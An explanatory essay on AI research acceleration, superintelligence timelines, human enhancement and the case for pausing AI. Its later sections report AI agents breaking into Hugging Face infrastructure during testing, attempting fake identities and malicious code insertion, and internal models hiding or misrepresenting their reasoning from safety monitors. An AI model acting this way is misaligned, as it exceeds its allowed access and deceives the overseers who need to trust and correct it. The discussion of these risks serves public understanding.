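If a training step takes ten seconds, a computer can complete nearly 90 million of them in one human generation. Finished models are a fairer comparison, and at one every six months, developers would produce 56 in a generation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then, in November, Fable 5.2. A single release can bring large gains. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score on a test of business workflows rose from 31.4 to 51.4 per cent, and the score on simulated robot tasks rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent.

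Copying matters as much as speed. A fast office connection can transfer a model with a trillion parameters in half an hour. To match the 700,000 Newtons and Einsteins on Bostrom's imaginary planet, engineers would need to build only one machine of that ability and find enough chips to run the copies. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can already direct hundreds of subordinate agents on one project, sometimes more than a thousand. But copies have the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

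Copies of a model also share skills less freely than the table might suggest. Human employees remember what they learn on the job, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. What one copy learns therefore reaches the others only through written notes or the next round of training.

The skull limits the size of the human brain, but hardware has no such fixed limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as about 50 million brains. Machines can also be sped up in ways that people can't. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

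Signals travel more than a million times faster in optical cable than in nerves, but machines do not think a million times faster than people, because a model performs an enormous number of calculations for every word. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps by themselves) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is still far below the speed of Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards.

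### When AI does the research

AI researchers spend much of their time reading, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and models can already do some of this work. A model that makes its developers faster helps them build the next model sooner, and that model may make them faster still. This is the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion, though people still do part of the work.

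The process will speed up only if the pace of research grows faster than the work each new model requires. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and every model doubles the pace. If each one needs the same amount of work, the intervals are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole series fits into two years. If each needs three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress then slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

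OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI believes this is the first step toward an automated AI researcher, which it aims to build by March 2028. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

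The company's November figures show that its agents help more with some tasks than others. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Some top researchers were running up computing bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

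A small randomised trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a cleaner measurement. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier the same year. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares a newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It also covers only one task, where success is easy to measure by timing the script.

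The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up progress across a whole company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimates that progress more broadly has roughly doubled in pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the increase.

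Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR also found no decisive proof that AI caused the acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives rival explanations, including greater spending on computing power and training aimed at agents' skills. All of these probably contributed, and their effects will be hard to separate because they happened together.

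### What could slow the cycle

A faster assistant helps only with the parts of the work it can do. If AI makes a share p of the research s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work in a research project tenfold. A project that took 100 days would then take 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the remaining work would limit how fast research could go.

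Chips are one likely bottleneck, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while developers can use a better algorithm as soon as somebody writes it. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years too. Data may run short because models have already trained on much of the good text people have written. Programs can generate endless new exercises in mathematics and coding, where they can check the answers, but not in diplomacy or in deciding what is worth studying.

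Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but some faults appear only in full-size training runs that last for months. The delays are longer outside computing. Even a very clever researcher running a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

So far these limits have not stopped the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) OpenAI is more guarded, and expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in its researchers' code and experiments. The two views are compatible, because a bottleneck that is harmless when research runs at twice its original speed could be decisive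 at ten times that original speed.

### What AI could do by December 2026

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays experienced professionals to do a large set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve of the form

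P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at four in five tasks that take people about 7 hours, and at one in five tasks that take them 108 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report that the longest horizon for a public model in November 2026 is twenty-seven hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the trend appears to have steepened slightly. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a full working year in the autumn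 of 2028.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's human professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a horizon of 27 hours refers to the time a new freelancer would need. A colleague who knew the project might need much less. Most of the tasks involve software, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

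The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, which means a client would still prefer the human's work on nearly six projects in ten. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 per cent.

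AI has gone furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed that the steps were valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

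Alpöge himself guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't understand why and can't yet learn much from the result. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

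Models do worse when a task needs judgement. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

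| Kind of work | Best evidence | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Riemann hypothesis | Beyond what any person had achieved, with a mathematician guiding the search |
| Software tasks with checkable answers | Time horizon of up to 27 hours | Often as good as skilled professionals or better |
| Paid freelance projects | 41.3 per cent at least as good as the professional's | Worse on most projects |
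| Designing useful research | No useful tests of AI ability designed | Clearly worse |

In Yudkowsky's terms, machines became strongly superhuman at chess long ago, and in mathematical proof they have at least helped to break the human record. Their abilities are also broad. With tools, Fable 5.2 correctly answers 74.2 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. But superhuman intelligence has to be general. Ordinary professionals still do better work than public models on most freelance projects, so no public model has superhuman intelligence, and superintelligence is even further away.

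### When might superintelligence arrive?

The forecasting group AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In November 2026 its members moved their forecasts earlier after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the pace of progress has nearly doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

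They mainly forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they define by a company's choice. It has arrived when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full simulation, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
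| Trend in how much each gain in general ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff report that AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |

All the members now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a machine would have superhuman intelligence, and would be a superintelligence once its lead was large. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software can keep the acceleration going without more chips. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, but that has no bearing on whether their dates are right.

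The dates are less independent than the number of methods suggests. Two of the methods rely on self-reports by staff or managers at AI companies, and the simulation relies on METR's estimate, which is based mostly on secret evidence. The forecasts are also unstable. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and his model put the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 per cent. That speed-up seems to have happened, so the model may be wrong about other things too, in either direction.

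Other forecasters have also had to shorten their timelines. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. The current trend in time horizons, if extended, reaches three-month projects in early 2028. But Good expected his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and AI researchers have often mistaken a promising method for a nearly finished one.

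Forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 means assuming that progress on checkable tasks will carry over quickly to judgement, and there is little evidence for that. But the case for machines as the fastest route would hold even if the forecast were thirty years too early, because superhuman AI would still arrive before the 2060s, when the first people from the longer form of iterated embryo selection could begin research.

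### Is intelligence a single scale?

Some sceptics reject the question of when machines will overtake us because they see intelligence as a collection of different abilities rather than a single quantity. The 2026 results support this description. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which Lee breaks down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led the general index with 166 points, against 164 for Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. METR expects that time horizons would range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

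This is a good reason to distrust any statement that AI has an IQ of 150, or that it reached human level on a certain date. IQ works for people because their abilities tend to rise and fall together, but a model's abilities don't have to. Even without a single scale for its abilities, a machine could surpass people at one kind of work after another until few or none were left. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks. So far, models seem to be behind in their weak areas rather than permanently stuck.

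### Do benchmarks mislead?

Many people who share METR's graph take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the tasks come mainly from software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this criticism. It compares such projections with data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for real tasks.

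Naam is right that these charts overstate what AI can do in an ordinary workplace. Real tasks depend on knowledge of earlier decisions, and they haven't been simplified so that a program can mark them. Critics have replied that some of the employees' requests may be impossible. If one in ten is impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 90 per cent of them, which makes an 80 per cent standard much harder to meet.

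The gap is smaller at a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their real horizon is probably two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. If ability at real work grows as fast as the benchmark, doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of one year and a 133-fold gap means about two. The disagreement therefore matters much less for the comparison with breeding than for next year's forecasts.

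Naam doubts that too. He found that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but this is the most serious evidence against a date in 2027. The Remote Labor Index supports that date, since its projects are real jobs and the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Neither measure is decisive, and freelance projects come with a written brief, which makes them better defined than most work inside a company.

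Test makers can also make a benchmark as hard as they like. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design and finance, and the best model scored 12 per cent. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but we can't tell how far AI is behind people unless people take the same test.

### Will returns diminish?

Spending on chips can't keep accelerating for long, so better methods would have to make up the difference. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Companies spend much of that money on computing power. If an industry with sales of $100 billion grew eightfold each year for three more years, its sales would reach $51 trillion, more than two fifths of the present world economy.

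The slowdown has not yet appeared in the results. METR's researchers find no sign that growth in time horizons is levelling off, but they add that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential one, so the data can't show where a levelling-off would begin. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth tested models without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. The other three mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

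Returns could therefore diminish in one field while another advances rapidly. An AI that was brilliant only at mathematics and programming would still speed up AI research, but people would have to supply the judgement, which would limit the gain according to the formula for partial automation.

### Are the achievements as new as they look?

In September 2026 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI companies were exaggerating. In *「超知能」近づく？*, a Japanese edition of their essay on the summer's AI news, they maintain that the mathematical results were less novel than they seemed, and that reports of "runaway" models breaking into computer systems described poor security. They also argue that calling models "runaway" shifts responsibility from companies to their products (Gebru and Bender, 2026).

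Their point about responsibility holds whatever AI can do. Their argument about mathematics is weaker now, because two months later Claude helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof cannot have been a disguised copy of an existing one, since none existed. A sceptic can still argue that Alpöge's guidance was essential, and that mathematics is unusually suited to machines because a program can check every line. Both points limit what we can infer from the proof about AI's ability in other fields, but neither makes the proof less original.

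### Brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces

Whole brain emulation would share most of AI's advantages, because people could copy an emulated mind, pause it and run it on faster hardware. Scientists would first have to map a whole human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

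To emulate a brain, scientists would also have to know more than its wiring, including how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Scientists published the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 neurons in 1986 but still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. Emulation trails AI partly because an unfinished emulation is of little use to anyone but scientists, while an unfinished AI can already write code and earn money to fund its successor.

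In research trials, implanted brain-computer interfaces have let people who could not speak produce 60 to 80 words a minute by trying to talk, about half the speed of normal conversation. This is a great benefit to someone with paralysis, but a healthy person can already talk faster and can read a screen without surgery. The implants record from at most a few thousand places in the brain, and faster communication with a computer would not by itself improve the user's thinking.

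Building pure AI has proved easier than amplifying people with computers, the opposite of what Vinge suspected in 1993. This is largely because AI can be tested and revised faster. Each new implant needs surgery, volunteers and years of safety checks, while developers can test a new version of a model the afternoon they make it. People do gain a great deal by working with AI, as Alpöge did, but they use a keyboard rather than an implant.

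## Should the fastest route be taken first?

Machines will probably become more intelligent than any human has ever been long before selection or gene editing could produce people who are. People can accept that forecast and still think the fastest route is the wrong one to take first, because it leaves less time to make the result safe. Some of the people who most firmly expect superintelligent machines want humans to become more capable before anyone builds one.

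### The case for more capable people first

Bostrom made this argument in 2014 in The Conversation, under the heading "Competent humans first, please". He wanted people to improve their own biology, for instance through genetic engineering, and to reform their institutions. He expected cleverer people to reach machine superintelligence sooner, but thought the transition would go better with them in charge.

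Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want AI development to stop while this happens. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, explains what they hope enhanced people would do. With a step filled in from a review of the book, the argument runs as follows:

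1. A superintelligence would be safe only if it pursued goals that people could live with. Researchers call the task of ensuring this "alignment", and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.
2. Engineers normally learn by failing, as the pioneers of flight did. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again, so Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the problem possibly "one-strike-and-you're-out".
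3. Researchers would therefore have to be right the first time, and know that they were right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge from an attractive theory.
4. Asking an AI for the answer would not help, because an AI able to find it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its work.
5. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to catch their own rationalisations and to stop expecting bad ideas to work. They would also start with ordinary human motives, which an AI does not.

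The fifth step is the most speculative. Nobody has met such a person, and no study shows that overconfidence disappears above some level of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. Others reject the premise that superintelligence would be so deadly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book contains much less evidence for this than its title suggests.

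The fullest case for enhancement comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote the genetic engineering of embryos, eggs and sperm (interviewed in Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, 2025). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) probably lowers the risk from AI. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk, he writes, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. He adds that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI.

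One reply to the first argument is that the present level of intelligence would not be a coincidence, since laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges elsewhere. Another is that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI because it would take longer to build any.

### How many people, and how long a halt?

MIRI's plan requires "a large number" of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, but gives no figure. Suppose it needs 1,000. If one enhanced person in ten also had the necessary judgement, and one in twenty of those chose this field, parents would need to have 200,000 enhanced children. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be widely available partly for this reason. Nobody knows how to select for wisdom, so it would have to occur by chance among many clever people.

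Waiting for them would mean halting AI development for decades. The first people from the longer form of iterated embryo selection could begin research in the 2060s at the earliest, and twenty years of work would take them into the 2080s, so the halt would last more than half a century. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of objections to his own view, one participant guesses that up to a billion dollars could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. Even then, the children would have to grow up, and with ten years of work after that, the halt would last about 35 to 40 years.

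Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But geneticists can learn which variants matter from people already alive, while nobody has comparable data on changing an adult's brain. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen expects research on enhancing adults to take decades too, unless governments fund it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also concedes that enhancing embryos will be almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world comes within 15 years.

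He thinks enhancement is still worth trying, because such AI may take longer than most people in the field expect. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it arrives and kills everyone, then making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The calculation is correct, but it also implies an 87 per cent chance that the AI arrives before year 40. At 30 per cent a year, the gain from finishing ten years early is less than one in a million. Without a halt, enhancement is a reasonable hedge in case AI progress is slow, but it offers almost no protection if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

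### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

A halt of that length would be very hard to maintain. If a ban had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Benson-Tilsen points out that inspectors could find the large data centres that train today's models, but not theorists working on ordinary computers. Those theorists could make the ban harder to enforce by finding methods that need less computing power. If the power needed halved each year, a project that required 100,000 chips at the start would need about 100 after ten years.

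Companies also have reason to go ahead when a competitor holds back. When Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Enhanced people might also speed up AI more than they improved its safety. Someone trying to make a model more capable can run many experiments at once, see which ones work, and get rich. Alignment researchers get less feedback, and often have to understand one obstacle before they can see the next. Benson-Tilsen therefore suspects that alignment needs a few extremely able people, while ordinary AI research can also use many who are very able. Speeding up AI and alignment research equally would not change which succeeded first. If dangerous AI were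 ten years away and a solution to alignment twenty, doubling the speed of both would bring the AI in five years and the solution in ten.

It is also uncertain whether these people would be wise or would choose to work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen compares intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A participant in the discussion notes that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is fairly weak evidence, since most people have other jobs and many disagree about the danger, but it suggests that high intelligence alone would not produce the workforce MIRI wants.

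MIRI accepts that fear of a power grab is "entirely reasonable". It would guard against one by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and designing their institutions well. But many of the methods must start with embryos, and nobody can tell which embryos will become altruists. Organisers could choose which families take part, but that would give them the kind of power that made the old breeding programmes dangerous. Giving everyone access, which Benson-Tilsen considers fairer, would leave motives unchecked. In either case, the children would be born partly to solve a problem their elders had created, and would need the freedom to refuse.

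Enhancement would still be worthwhile even if nobody ever solved alignment, because a modest rise in ability could help with disease and government as well as AI. But it is a poor reason to expect safe superintelligence, because most of the safety would have to come from the halt.

### Risk that grows and risk taken once

Whether a halt would be worthwhile depends on two kinds of risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from remaining in a situation. For example, the total chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth grows with every year we have no defence. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting does not increase a step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time well.

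Small yearly risks add up over a long halt. If the yearly chance of human extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 per cent, the total over fifty years is about 5 per cent. Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. A fifty-year halt would then improve humanity's chance of survival if it cut that risk to below about 16 per cent. But if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1 per cent, the total over fifty years would be 39 per cent, and waiting would lower the chance of survival even if it made AI perfectly safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise concludes that delay helps when the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks that a superintelligence could reduce.

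Bostrom's 2014 book judged the risk of waiting to be low compared with the risk of creating superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the lack of visible alien civilisations. Something seems to stop civilisations from spreading through space. A hostile superintelligence would probably spread as visibly as its makers, so it is unlikely to be the obstacle. If the obstacle lies in our future, it is therefore probably some other danger, and waiting may be riskier than AI. This argument is much weaker if life or intelligence rarely begins, because we would then have already passed the obstacle. An AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space itself.

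A halt also has state risks, since weaker AI could still help someone make a biological weapon, and secret projects could continue. Some of those projects might be run by people willing to take a worse gamble than the public would accept. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people who wanted to live longer to accept more.

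### What would people lose by waiting?

Bostrom now argues for a much shorter wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. People go on dying during any delay, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

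(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Life expectancy is a poor guide on its own, as the 97 per cent figure shows. Few people would accept a 97 per cent risk of immediate death for a 3 per cent chance of an enormously long life. Bostrom agrees that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His later models account for this reluctance, which lengthens the recommended delays.

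He also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the chance of catastrophe. His equations imply that people should keep waiting as long as that chance is higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies this rule.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
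|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | none | none | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety research favours an early launch in this model because people die while safety improves little. However, the model overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but the real rate is about 0.76 per cent. With the real rate, the nine-year wait in the middle row becomes about twenty years, or somewhat less if the ageing of today's population is included.

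The model also counts only people now alive. Anyone who cares whether future generations exist should accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent them all. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, though it may form part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and objects that his chance of reaching 65 depends so much on an AI company's chief executive.

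Still, the deaths that Bostrom describes are real, and advocates of a halt need to count them. The old, the sick and the very poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one.

### Does safety research need more capable models?

Bostrom also argues for speed because he thinks safety research will progress fastest once a superintelligent system exists. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess. Once they have it, they can test it in confinement, look for its faults and use it to help with their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

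Benson-Tilsen agrees that the most important problems mostly appear only in an actual superintelligence, but concludes that experiments are a dangerous way to solve them. The disagreement is about whether researchers can confine a superintelligence well enough to study it and survive a mistake. If they can, building one gives them information that decades of theory might miss, but if they can't, running the first serious test means taking the step that both sides fear.

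In 2026 researchers learned a good deal from stronger models, often by watching them misbehave. But the tests may be getting less reliable. Safety monitors depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning before it acts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it. If so, researchers might test the real system and still misjudge it.

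### The same ethical test, applied to AI

The most serious ethical problem with building superintelligence is that people might lose control of it. The breeding programmes took control from the people in them, but later governments could close the institutions and repeal the laws. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might stop anyone from correcting the mistake.

Public evidence of this danger grew during 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes ignore limits their developers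 meant them to respect and that containment can fail, though they don't show that a model has the goal of seizing power.

Mills reports that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of her sources think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, and she does not say how many employees share these doubts. But these employees know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, and neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

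The risk also falls on people who have not agreed to it. An average loss of 8,000 lives was reason enough to question whether a few astronomers should transmit to aliens on everyone's behalf. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction from AI means an average loss of about 80 million lives. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, while a few AI companies are imposing this risk on everyone without it.

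If the gamble succeeded, the companies might say that they had harmed nobody. Bowen (2021), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, discusses a person who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate as the target. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is rarely, if ever, a harm in itself, so it must be wrong for some other reason. On that view, a good outcome would not prove that the companies had the right to take the risk. Delay, like waiting for aliens, would also lead to deaths without everyone's consent. Neither side can get the consent of eight billion people, but a public decision by accountable governments would be much closer to consent than a private one.

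Concentrated power is a danger even if the machines do exactly what their owners want. Breeding gives power to whoever defines merit, but only over later generations. A company with obedient superintelligent workers could gain an advantage over every other company and most governments within a few years. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and sell only products based on them. This would reduce misuse by outsiders but concentrate power further, and Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that it would not make the models safe.

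Finally, the systems might have moral status, meaning that what happens to them would matter for their own sake. Bostrom's paper lists "digital minds with moral status" among the considerations it sets aside. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, and a model's statements about having them are weak evidence because it learned to write from people, who do have them. Developers can copy, alter or delete a system without wronging it if it has no experiences, but if it has them, they may be creating workers who cannot leave and training them to be content with that. This worry resembles the one about a government breeding people for obedience.

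Copying would multiply the harm of wrongly assuming that a machine is not conscious. If a company ran a million copies of a system with a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious minds would be 10,000, though either all the copies would be conscious or none would. Enhanced people would plainly be conscious and have rights, so nobody would have the right to destroy them if the project went wrong. Shutting down an unconscious machine would be easier to justify, provided its makers were still able to do it.

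### Where proposals to pause or limit AI stand

As of early December 2026, no government had halted the development of more capable AI. Proposals to do so differ mainly in what they would stop and for how long.

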